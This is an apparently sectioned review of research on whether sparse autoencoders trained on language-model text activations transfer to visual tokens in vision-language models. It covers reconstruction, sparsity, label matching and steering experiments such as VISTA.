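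Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings from the COCO collection of captioned photographs. Unlike a text-trained SAE, these SAEs learned from both pictures and text, so they could have used one feature for both whenever that helped. For each feature i, with strength z_i, the team calculated a modality score:

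$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. When the team weighted each feature by its average strength, almost all of the weight was on features for images alone or text alone.

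Features that fire on only one modality may still transfer, because some of their directions are close to neutral between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Many of the strongest features separated them well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

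The team's explanation is the threshold effect from the worked example. If a feature's inputs are slightly higher on average in one modality, a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring features will consistently select it for that modality and not for the other. A direction can therefore carry meaning shared by text and images even if the feature built on it activates for only one. So an inactive feature in a text-trained SAE doesn't prove that the concept's direction is missing from the image.

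To find features that do the same job in different modalities, the team defined a bridge score for each pair:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of feature i's strength on a picture and feature j's strength on the matching caption. The second is the similarity of the two features' decoder directions d. A pair scores highly only if the features fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For example, a feature for pictures of surfboards scored highly with a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

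The bridges show how a model can relate pictures to captions with few shared features. They are less useful to someone whose SAE learned only from text, because that SAE may lack the image feature that a bridge connects.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random starting points. The resulting dictionaries had a match score of 0.16 across all 4,096 features, where 1 is a perfect match, but 0.92 across the 512 strongest, which account for about 99% of the total activation. The remaining features are unstable and include rare concepts such as yaks, so a transfer result for one rare feature may not hold in a second SAE trained on the same data.

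Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) that thresholds are not the whole explanation. They trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They then matched image features to text features by how strongly they fired together on pictures and their captions, and measured the cosine distance between the matched decoder directions. This distance is 0 when two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles.

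Better-matched pairs tended to be closer, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of 0. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball were 0.42 apart, and those for policemen were 0.50 apart. Larger versions of all four models showed the same general pattern.

To see what 0.42 would mean for a text-trained feature, suppose that its encoder points exactly along the text direction and its bias is −1. The feature would then receive only 58% of the concept's strength in a picture. With invented strengths for illustration, a concept of strength 3 would activate the feature at 2 on text and 0.74 on a picture, while a concept of strength 1.5 would activate it at 0.5 on text and not at all on a picture. The feature would therefore miss faint or partial examples of a concept first.

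Different directions also make the shift harder to correct. If concept i has direction φ_i in images and ψ_i in text, then the shift for a particular input is

$$m = \sum_i z_i\,(\varphi_i - \psi_i)$$

Subtracting one average vector from every image would remove only the part that images have in common, not the part that depends on which concepts are present.

I would treat the distances as upper estimates, because some of the 0.42 could come from the SAEs rather than from a difference between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that SAEs trained on identical data disagree about rare features. A useful baseline would be the distance between matched features in two SAEs both trained on images. Lee and colleagues prove that any modality gap implies at least one concept with different directions, but their proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same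 concepts at the same strengths, and real captions leave out most of what is in the picture.

Their retrieval experiment, which used feature strengths to pick the right caption for a picture, is harder to dismiss. With one SAE trained on both modalities, the top choice was correct 6.1% of the time. With separate SAEs it was correct 0.0% of the time, as expected, since features with the same number in the two dictionaries are unrelated. After they used captioned pictures to pair up the features, without changing any directions, the figure rose to 16.0%. So image and text features do correspond, but finding the matches took millions of paired examples.

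### Inside the language model

None of this shows what happens in vision-language models like those Venhoff and colleagues or Anthropic studied. Lee and colleagues leave LLaVA-type models to future work. These models use only CLIP's image encoder and get their text activations from a separate language model, so the distance between CLIP's image and text embeddings is not the distance between visual tokens and the language model's activations. A projector can also rotate, stretch or delete directions, which could remove a shift or create a new one, and the language model's layers then change the visual tokens further.

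Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found a gap inside the language model too. They fed images, video and audio through trained projectors into a frozen Vicuna-7B and compared the resulting activations with those for text. Text activations pointed in similar directions to one another, as did image activations, but the similarity between the two groups was much lower. Visual tokens also had larger norms than text tokens, at least in the early layers, and changed less from layer to layer.

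Yet images and text seemed to use much the same weights. Shukor and Cord picked out the most important weights for each dataset and compared the selections, dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. Two sets of questions about images overlapped by 0.69, and one of them overlapped by 0.65 with a set of text captions. The high overlap is not very informative by itself, since two random selections would overlap by 0.54 if each kept 70% of the weights, and large weights tend to count as important on any input. But the overlap between images and text was only 0.04 lower than the overlap between the two image sets.

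The same weights can process both images and text despite a gap between their activations, if most of that gap lies in directions that don't affect the weights' output. Shukor and Cord's measurements fit this explanation. Images and text stayed clearly apart in the residual stream but were more alike in the updates that each layer computes, most of all just after attention. This suggests that SAEs trained on those updates might transfer better than the usual ones trained on the residual stream, although the experiment didn't involve SAEs.

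Other papers disagree about whether the gap closes. *MoDES* (2025) and *HiViS* (2025), both about making vision-language models run faster, include plots in which visual and text tokens remain separate. *MoDES* reports a consistent gap across its model's layers, and *HiViS* shows a flat plane dividing the two. But *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that visual tokens gradually merge with the language space when they enter at the model's input, as in LLaVA, and stay apart in designs that inject visual information layer by layer.

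These findings conflict less than they appear to. Two groups of activations can be separable along one direction and overlap along all the others, as in the worked example, where only the third dimension separates images from text. The evidence for merging also comes from a projection onto three dimensions, which could hide a remaining difference. Neither a dividing plane nor a merged cloud of points gives w·m for each feature, which is the useful quantity for an SAE.

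A model can also use a picture without its visual tokens ever resembling text. An attention head can read a visual token through one set of weights and write the result, in another direction, to a later word token. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes something like this. In the model it examines, visual tokens change little through the early layers, while text tokens receive a much larger update near the end. The paper concludes that visual information must align with the language representations before it can affect the output.

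If that is how most models work, a text-trained feature for bridges might not fire on any patch of the bridge but fire on the words of the answer. That could be enough for a monitor, as long as the model's answer depends on the bridge. But it is awkward to test, because a feature can also fire on a word token when the question has already named the object. Venhoff and colleagues left word tokens out of their matching test for this reason. A question such as "What is in this picture?" would avoid the problem.

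## What happens when a text-trained SAE is run on visual tokens?

Reusing a text-trained SAE on images would save a lot of work. Kravets and colleagues estimate that training Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, took about 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They also estimate that relabelling the features for Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model. Several teams have therefore tested existing SAEs on open vision-language models, and the results depend heavily on the layer and the model.

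### A frozen model as a yardstick

Venhoff and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They trained a projector to link CLIP's image encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 2B, first on 595,000 captioned pictures and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then ran the Gemma Scope SAEs on the visual tokens at all 26 of Gemma's layers.

Freezing the language model also makes the SAEs' reconstruction error easier to interpret. With Gemma's weights fixed, the SAEs fit its text activations as well as they did before, so any extra error on visual tokens comes from those tokens. If the team had trained Gemma on pictures too, its text activations would have drifted away from those the SAEs had learned, and a high error on visual tokens could have come from the drift, the pictures, or both.

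Google trained these SAEs on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, while Venhoff and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, so the SAEs are slightly mismatched to the model. They ran text through the tuned version too, so the mismatch affects the results for both text and images.

Freezing the language model also makes it somewhat less accurate on images. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, the frozen model answered 39.6% correctly, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, a larger system whose language model was also trained on images. On POPE, which tests whether a model's answers include objects that aren't in the image, it scored 72.6% against 87%. When Gemma misreads an image, its SAE features may accurately reflect the misreading and still count as a failure to match the image.

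### Three measures, layer by layer

Written out for layer l and its N visual tokens v, the reconstruction error is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i^l - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_i^l) \rVert_2^2$$

The share of active features, with the zero norm counting those above zero, is

$$S_l = \frac{1}{F}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(v_i^l) \rVert_0$$

The third measure is the matching rate, the share of images that pass GPT-4o's check of the three strongest labels.

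Venhoff and colleagues computed the first two on 5,000 examples and the third on 1,000. Each example came with a question and an answer, which they used to build a text-only version that began "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer and then the question. This version conveys in words some of what the picture shows, and the SAE's results on it provide a reference for a good fit.

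In the early layers, the SAEs activated a large share of their features on visual tokens but reconstructed them poorly, and the feature labels seldom matched the image. In later layers, the reconstruction error and the share of active features fell, the rate of matching labels rose steeply, and all three measures converged around layer 18. A text-trained SAE on an early layer of this model would therefore be nearly useless for interpreting images, even though it works on text at the same layer.

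That last point is an advantage of SAEs over the logit lens, an older method that interprets an activation by finding the output words it is closest to. The logit lens gives sensible results mainly in later layers, where activations start to resemble the model's output, so late convergence under the logit lens could be due to a limitation of the method. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer, so the early misfit reflects the visual tokens themselves.

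The matching rate is the most important of the three curves. Error and the number of active features could both fall simply because the visual token vectors get shorter from layer to layer, but that wouldn't make the labels start to match the images.

Venhoff and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4o would accept a match between one picture's labels and a different, randomly chosen picture. That baseline would have been useful because vague labels fit many images. The early-layer results partly make up for its absence. GPT-4o applied the same rule there and accepted far fewer matches, so it was evidently not approving everything.

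Even so, the test covers very few of the SAE's activations. If 100 features fired on each of 256 visual tokens, for instance, each picture would produce 25,600 activations per layer, and the test would use only the three strongest features. The other activations could be mostly right or mostly noise without changing the matching rate.

The rule for discarding common features may also remove correct ones. People appear in far more than 5% of ordinary photographs, so a feature that reliably detected people would exceed the 5% limit and be discarded. The rule is sensible for finding informative features, but because of it we can learn little from the matching rate about the most common concepts.

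Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual representations are "fully mapped" onto the language model's features from around layer 18. Two averages and a test of three features are too little evidence for "fully". The averages could look good even if the SAE failed on a few patches, and those patches might contain the object of interest.

They also suggest that the vision encoder's output is better suited to Gemma's later layers than to its early ones, which would make the first layer a poor place to insert it. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the 17 layers the visual tokens pass through before layer 18 translate them into a form the SAE fits. To tell the two apart, one could train a projector to insert visual tokens directly at layer 18 and see whether the SAE there fits them immediately.

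The simpler explanation fits Schwettmann and colleagues' finding that some neurons in GPT-J translate pictures into nouns, although most of those neurons were at much earlier relative depths. Both findings could hold even in the same model, because a neuron that adds a "horse" direction to a visual token doesn't remove whatever else is in the vector. The token can therefore contain the model's own representation of a horse many layers before an SAE can reconstruct the whole vector.

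Anthropic's SAEs use activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The same relative depth in Gemma 2 2B is layer 13, which is before the curves converge. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's examples, since Sonnet is a different model and individual features can work at layers where the average results are still poor.

### Other encoders and larger models

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements on projectors trained in the ordinary way, as a baseline for their own method. They found the same delayed convergence in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The matching rate rose in later layers with all three vision encoders they used, CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA.

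The SAE features also matched with DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learned from pictures without captions. The match therefore doesn't require an encoder trained on captions, as CLIP was, even though that training could have arranged CLIP's output in a language-like way.

The layer of convergence is less stable. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the curves for images and text met only near the end of the network, later than the layer 18 that Venhoff and colleagues found with CLIP. In Llama 3.1 8B, the visual tokens never converged. The pattern of poor early fit and good late fit is well supported for Gemma 2, but it needs to be checked separately in other models.

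### When the language model has also trained on images

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative result, from tests on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. LLaVA-NeXT follows the LLaVA design and is built on the language model Mistral-7B. Chameleon converts each picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, rather than using the usual kind of projector, and processes them in one sequence with the words. Anole is a variant of Chameleon that can also generate images.

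For each model, the team trained one SAE on 100,000 samples of text from the Pile and another, which they call SAE-V, on 100,000 web documents from Obelics that mix text with images. They then compared the two. These are the average numbers of active features:

| Model | Text-trained SAE | SAE trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
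| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

When run on visual tokens, the text-trained SAE in Chameleon is no longer usefully sparse. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE never having encountered such tokens. But the text-trained SAE in Anole, a close relative of Chameleon, used only 62.1 features, so unfamiliar tokens can't be the whole explanation.

On visual tokens, the text-trained SAE's reconstructions were worse than replacing every activation with zeros in both Chameleon and Anole. Measuring only sparsity would have missed this failure in Anole, because an average of 62.1 active features looks normal.

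It is hard to say how badly a text-trained SAE reconstructs visual tokens, because Lou and colleagues' measure is unclear. They define it as squared error, but they also report percentage gaps from the original activations. Those activations have a squared error of zero by definition, so a percentage gap from them can't be calculated. They are probably reporting how well the model predicts text after the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. They also don't separate visual tokens from the surrounding text.

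A bigger problem is that the text-trained SAEs did poorly on text too. SAE-V's loss was 38.3% of the text-trained SAE's loss on the multimodal models, with images, and 50.6% on the underlying language models, without them. An SAE trained on text should at least match SAE-V on a text-only model. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the SAEs were trained or from differences between the Pile and Obelics, and the images account for at most the rest.

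An SAE trained on text activations from Mistral-7B and another trained on text activations from LLaVA-NeXT had almost the same loss in every setting. Training the language model on images had apparently changed it too little to affect the SAE much. For models of the LLaVA type, then, freezing the language model makes the experiment cleaner but may not be essential for transfer.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* compares the reconstruction of text and visual tokens more fairly, because its error measure adjusts for variance. It found that visual tokens were harder to reconstruct even for SAEs trained on them. The experiment took SAEs trained on a text-only Llama and continued training them on activations from a multimodal version. SAEs that continued on text soon had errors close to zero, while those that continued on images, or on whole sequences of images and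 text, learned more slowly and levelled off at a higher error.

The same experiment provides some evidence for transfer. SAEs that started from random directions did worst, so the dictionary learned from text was a useful starting point for a multimodal model. This does not show that the text features work on images unchanged.

### Dolphins, clouds and cloud computing

These averages don't show which features fire on a given picture. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues examined this in a 2024 LessWrong post, which they describe as work in progress. They used LLaVA-Gemma, a vision-language model that Intel built on the first version of Gemma 2B, and an SAE with 16,384 features that someone else had trained on the original Gemma. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They ran the SAE directly on the 576 visual tokens from each picture.

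They took 100 pictures per class and discarded any feature that turned up in more than 1,000 of the 10,000. Then they listed the features that the pictures in each class most often had in common. The top feature for two of the classes changed with depth as follows, with the number of pictures out of 100 in brackets:

| Layer | Dolphin | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
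| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The labels are nonsense at layer 0 and mostly sensible by layer 10, a little over halfway through the model. This agrees with the curves from Gemma 2 and makes them easier to believe, because here anyone can compare the labels with the classes without relying on GPT-4o's evaluation.

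The second most common feature for clouds at layer 12 is labelled "cloud computing", and it appeared in 89 of the 100 pictures. A photograph of the sky looks nothing like a data centre, so the most likely explanation is that the model had turned the picture into something close to the word "cloud", and that this feature responds to the word. An SAE trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma supports this, because its top feature for the same class was for the word "cloud" in various contexts and appeared in 80 of 100 pictures.

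This is good evidence that visual tokens end up represented in the language model's terms. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on labels, because a person who read only the feature's description would conclude that the pictures showed computing infrastructure. The same mistake could happen with any dangerous concept whose name also has an innocent meaning.

Some other mismatches are harder to explain. At layer 10, a feature for characters in stories appeared in 62 of 100 skyscraper pictures, and one for ageing skin appeared in 59 of 100 cloud pictures. A feature can also be unrelated to the class but match something else in the picture. One labelled as references to the sun appeared in 57 skyscraper pictures and 47 cloud pictures, and both kinds of picture tend to show the sky.

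Counts such as 88 out of 100 overstate sensitivity, because Chen and colleagues picked each feature for being common in those same pictures. A fair measurement would require choosing the feature by its label first, then running it on pictures that played no part in the choice. The post also doesn't report how often the dolphin features appeared in each of the other 99 classes, so readers can't work out their specificity.

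### What a classifier can and can't show

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from its SAE features. They added up each feature's strength across the visual tokens, or kept only the strongest few features per token, and sometimes recorded only whether a feature was on or off. On/off features worked best, especially when the classifier had few features to use. Of the three layers they tried (6, 10 and 17), layer 10 worked best.

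The post measures performance by macro F1, which scores each class on both missed pictures and false alarms and then averages the scores, with 1 being perfect. It compares 0.83 "from LLaVa" with 0.85 for the vision encoder alone and concludes that the SAE features recover nearly all of the encoder's performance. But it lists the 0.83 among the baselines, so it is unclear whether this is the score of the SAE features.

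A linear probe on LLaVA-Gemma's ordinary activations scored only 0.48, but it read a single token that marks the end of the image, while the SAE classifier could use all 576 visual tokens. A probe on the average of those 576 activations would have been a fairer comparison.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of transfer, because the classifier never uses the features' labels. At layer 0, the feature for cooking recipes appeared in 30 of the 100 dolphin pictures. A classifier could score well by treating that feature as a sign of dolphins, even though the feature's meaning hadn't carried over. Thousands of random directions with a ReLU would also preserve a lot of information about a picture, so the obvious control is an SAE of the same size with random weights. If it scored nearly as well, the classification result would show mainly that the visual tokens contain information about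 the picture, and would be very weak evidence about the features.

The same objection applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They ran Gemma Scope SAEs on activations from PaliGemma 2, Google's vision-language model based on Gemma 2, and used the features to classify CIFAR-100 images, 20 Indian dishes and 102 kinds of flower. The best method had also worked for text. It summed each feature's activity across the sequence and recorded whether the total was above 1.

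The paper's claim that the features generalise to images "in a zero-shot manner" is true only of the SAE, which was not trained on images. The classifier was trained on labelled images from each dataset, which is different from recognising a dish using a feature already labelled with that dish's name.

It is also unclear whether the features came from visual tokens. Gallifant and colleagues fed the model "image-text pairs", and their formula sums features over all the tokens in a sequence, which would include the words. Word tokens can pick up information from a picture, and finding it there is a much easier test for an SAE trained on text than finding it on visual tokens. If the text named the dish or the flower, the test would be trivial. The team calls this part of the paper preliminary and asks for a study designed for multimodal models.

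The teams behind the paper and the LessWrong post overlap, and the paper's appendix repeats the dolphin and cloud results, so the paper also isn't an independent confirmation of the post.

### Overlap between two written answers

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report another result that seems to show transfer in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They asked LLaVA 1.5 to define a concept without showing it a picture, for example by asking "What is a clock?", and recorded the SAE features that fired. Then they showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description, without naming the object in the request. The most active features in the two cases overlapped substantially for nearly all the classes they examined.

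However, Olson and colleagues trained the SAE on LLaVA's activations while it captioned pictures from ImageNet. The SAE had learned from a model that was processing images, so the overlap can't show that text-trained features transfer. For the images, they also took the features from LLaVA's written response. If LLaVA was given a picture of a clock and wrote "a clock on a wall", both sets of features came from text about clocks. They would probably overlap even if the SAE were useless on visual tokens.

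Olson and colleagues also trained SAEs on the projector's output and on layer 6 of the language model, then compared which image patches activated features in each. The main regions were the same, but additional patches were active at layer 6. This suggests that visual tokens stay tied to particular places in the image through the early layers. They present both findings as qualitative and preliminary.

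### Newer models and new dictionaries

Some researchers train new SAEs on images instead of testing text-trained ones. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on 1.5 billion activations from visual and text tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains SAEs only on visual tokens, 280 per picture, from layer 26 of 35 in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Neither design can test whether features learned from text carry over to images, because all the SAEs were trained on visual tokens.

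The tools for a stronger version of the original test now exist. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on images and text together. Running the three measures on these models would show whether late convergence also occurs when the language model has been trained on images, a question Venhoff and colleagues left for future work. It would also show whether the fit improves with size within one family.

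### The studies against the four tests

The table marks each study that used or appeared to use text-trained features. For Kravets and colleagues, it covers only the projectors trained in the ordinary way. With those projectors, most attempts to use SAE directions to change the model's description of a picture failed.

| Study | Tokens read | Reconstruction | Sparsity | Matching | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
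| Venhoff and colleagues | Visual | Good in later layers | Good in later layers | Good in later layers, for the three strongest features | Not tested |
| Kravets and colleagues | Visual | Good in later layers of Gemma 2 only | Good in later layers of Gemma 2 only | Better in later layers of Gemma 2 only | Mostly failed |
| Lou and colleagues | Visual and text together | Worse than zeros in two of three models | Failed in Chameleon | Not tested | Not tested |
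| Chen and colleagues | Visual | Not tested | Not tested | Sensible in many examples from layer 10 on | Not tested |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Not specified | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, since the classifiers ignore labels | Not tested |
| Olson and colleagues | LLaVA's written answers | Not a test of transfer, as the SAE had trained on a model viewing images | Same | Same | Same |

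## Can transfer be improved by training, and do the features control what the model sees?

Ordinary projector training does not use the SAE, so Kravets and colleagues added it to the training objective. They presented this method, VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Training the projector to fit the SAE

VISTA leaves the vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs unchanged and trains only a linear projector. The objective is the sum of two losses:

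$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \mathcal{L}_{SAE}$$

The term L_CE is the ordinary one, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the correct caption or answer. The added term is the SAE's reconstruction error on visual tokens, averaged over a set of layers M:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(v^l) - v^l \rVert_2^2$$

Here v^l is a visual token at layer l. Kravets and colleagues used the first five layers. A visual token's value at the fifth layer depends on the projector and every earlier layer, so the projector has to produce vectors that the SAEs can still reconstruct after the language model has processed them.

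With ordinary projectors, visual tokens fit the SAEs only in the late layers of Gemma 2 and in no layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With the added loss, visual tokens matched text in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer on, in all three language models. The matching rate roughly tripled on average with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, and Llama reached rates similar to Gemma's.

The better reconstruction is unsurprising because the training directly minimised reconstruction error. The matching rate is stronger evidence because the loss doesn't use the feature labels.

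The improvement also holds for pictures unlike the training photographs. The matching rate was 63% on familiar kinds of image and 58% on 500 images that included clip art, sketches, paintings and infographics. But a match requires only one of three labels to fit, so even with VISTA, all three labels were wrong for more than a third of the familiar images. On the 500 more varied images, about 0.42% of the dictionary, or roughly 70 features, was active on each visual token, compared with 0.48% on text.

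### What the constraint costs

The added loss made some models worse at understanding pictures. These are some of the scores with and without it:

| Language model and encoder | Benchmark | Ordinary projector | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, DINOv2 | GQA, exact answers | 43.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLIP | POPE, recall | 74.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, I-JEPA | POPE, recall | 83.6% | 59.1% |
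| Gemma 2 9B, CLIP | GQA, exact answers | 49.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DINOv2 | GQA, exact answers | 41.0% | 51.6% |

Recall on POPE is the share of objects in the picture that the model correctly identifies as present. The drops with CLIP and I-JEPA matter for monitoring, because the SAE can't be used to find an object that the model has failed to detect. With DINOv2, recall on Gemma 2 2B rose from 61.5% to 70.6%. Llama improved on most benchmarks with all three encoders.

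Kravets and colleagues suggest that making visual tokens resemble text uses up a small model's limited capacity. Alternatively, the text dictionary may lack good directions for some visual details, so a projector constrained by the SAE drops them. A larger language model would help if capacity is the problem, but missing directions would require a dictionary trained on images.

Constraining more layers helped only up to a point. When the team constrained all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching rate fell in the last layers. They chose to constrain the first five because this kept benchmark scores closest to those of an ordinary projector.

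### Where in the picture a feature fires

To change one object in a picture, it helps if the object's feature fires on the patches that show it. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 380 COCO photographs. At each layer, they took the three strongest features, kept those whose labels named an object in the picture, and checked whether the most active visual token was inside that object's bounding box. The table gives the share that passed:

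| Vision encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

CLIP's training on whole captions does little to make it keep information about a cat at the patches that show the cat, whereas DINOv2's training rewards it for representing what each patch contains. The strongest activations on an image also came from only about five different visual tokens across all layers with CLIP, compared with about nine with DINOv2.

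CLIP's score rises from 0.201 to 0.642 when only the language model and its projector change. CLIP's output must therefore contain a lot of information about location that the features in Gemma 2 2B don't reflect. It would also help to know the scores expected by chance, because a randomly chosen token falls inside a box covering 20% of the picture 20% of the time. DINOv2 scores far above chance, but CLIP with Gemma 2 2B may not.

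### Removing and replacing objects

The steering experiment used 100 COCO photographs, each with a target object covering 2% to 30% of the picture. Kravets and colleagues used the object's known bounding box to choose which visual tokens to edit. In the first three layers of Gemma, they subtracted ten times the decoder direction of the object's feature to remove the object, or added ten times the decoder direction of another object's feature to replace it.

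A language model then graded the new description. It gave 2 points if the edit worked and the description contained no invented details, 1 if the edit worked but the description did contain some, and 0 if the edit failed. The team compared VISTA with two methods that edit CLIP's representation of the picture before it reaches the language model. VisionSAE uses an SAE trained on whole-image representations, and PatchSAE uses one trained on patches. The counts below are for 2, 1 and 0 points, all with Gemma 2 2B as the language model for VISTA and the ordinary projectors:

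| Method | Encoder | Removal counts | Removal mean | Replacement counts | Replacement mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary projector | CLIP | 13 / 20 / 67 | 0.46 | 16 / 6 / 78 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
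| PatchSAE | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

With DINOv2, the added loss cut failures from 88 to 4 for removal and from 97 to 13 for replacement. Results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that directions learned from text can control what a model reports about a picture, provided the projector has learned to fit them.

The comparison with the two vision-only methods is less controlled, because they use CLIP and VISTA's best results use DINOv2. Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA improves on the better of the two by 35% on removal and 47% on replacement. With CLIP, however, VISTA scored below both, and the added loss made steering worse than with an ordinary projector. Much of VISTA's lead could therefore come from the encoder. VisionSAE also removed objects almost as reliably as VISTA with DINOv2 (95 times against 96), and it scored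 lower because of the details it made the model invent.

The ordinary projectors may also do better than these scores suggest. The team steered them with the same procedure, in the early layers where their visual tokens fit the SAE worst. If those tokens are also longer vectors, an edit of the same size changes them proportionally less. Tuning the layer and strength for each projector would make the comparison fairer.

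Even when a removal succeeded, the model often described something else in the object's place. When the team removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there. When they removed a bird from a branch, it described a fish hanging from a tree. Subtracting a direction leaves an altered vector in the patches rather than restoring the background behind the object, so the model still describes something there.

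Kravets and colleagues also steered concepts that matter more for safety, but they show these only as examples. After they added a "danger" direction to the patches showing a dog, the model changed its answer from yes to no when asked whether the dog was safe to approach. Similar edits made it deny that a dog was happy and say that another was asleep. With one picture per concept, we can't tell how often this works, or whether the "danger" feature would fire on a dog that really was dangerous.

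VISTA's results are weak evidence about models trained without it, including Claude 3 Sonnet. A developer could adopt the method with a moderate amount of computing, since training the projector took about 200 hours on one A100 chip for the smaller models and 290 for the larger ones. But VISTA relies on a frozen language model that already has SAEs.

### Steering vision with vectors from text

If ordinary multimodal models use the same directions for text and images, a direction found in text should affect how they process images, even without special training. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* by adding vectors from text-only language models to the activations of vision-language models built on those language models.

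In a post with the same title, the team describes how they made the vectors. They wrote 20 short sentences for each concept and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" for spatial relations. They then tried three methods:

- SAE features: find the features that fire most strongly on the marked words, have a language model discard the irrelevant ones, and average the directions of the rest, of which there were fewer than ten per layer.
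- Mean shift: subtract the average activation on the other words from the average on the marked words.
- Linear probe: train a classifier to tell marked words from other words and use the direction it learns.

The best-known gains come from mean shift, not from SAEs. Gan and colleagues report that mean shift raised accuracy on the CV-Bench benchmark by up to 7.3 percentage points for spatial relations and 3.3 for counting. Each task had 150 test questions, so those gains amount to 11 and 5 more correct answers. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, mean shift raised the Idefics3 model's counting accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%.

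SAE vectors did nearly as well as mean shift overall. Across the datasets where the team hadn't tuned the layer or the strength, the average gain was 7.6 points for mean shift, 6.0 for SAE features, 3.9 for the probe and 1.0 for a carefully chosen prompt. SAE vectors did particularly well on What'sUp-A, a set of photographs of simply arranged household objects, where the best gain was 15.8 points.

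These results show that directions from text can help a multimodal model answer questions about pictures, but the directions may not change how the model represents the pictures. For each new dataset, the team used 25 or 50 examples to decide whether to add the vector to the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. An edit to the text tokens might only make the model give more weight to a word like "left" in the question. The post also doesn't compare the vectors with random ones tuned the same way, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the tuning.

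One demonstration avoids the problem with text tokens by steering only the visual tokens. The team showed PaliGemma 2 10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a Gemma Scope direction for "red" to those tokens at layer 20. The model's answer was still yellow-orange at a low strength, but changed to orange at a moderate strength and red at a high strength. The intermediate answer suggests that the text direction combined with the colour in the image rather than just making the model output "red". However, the demonstration used only one image and one concept, and a direction unrelated to colour would have been a useful control.

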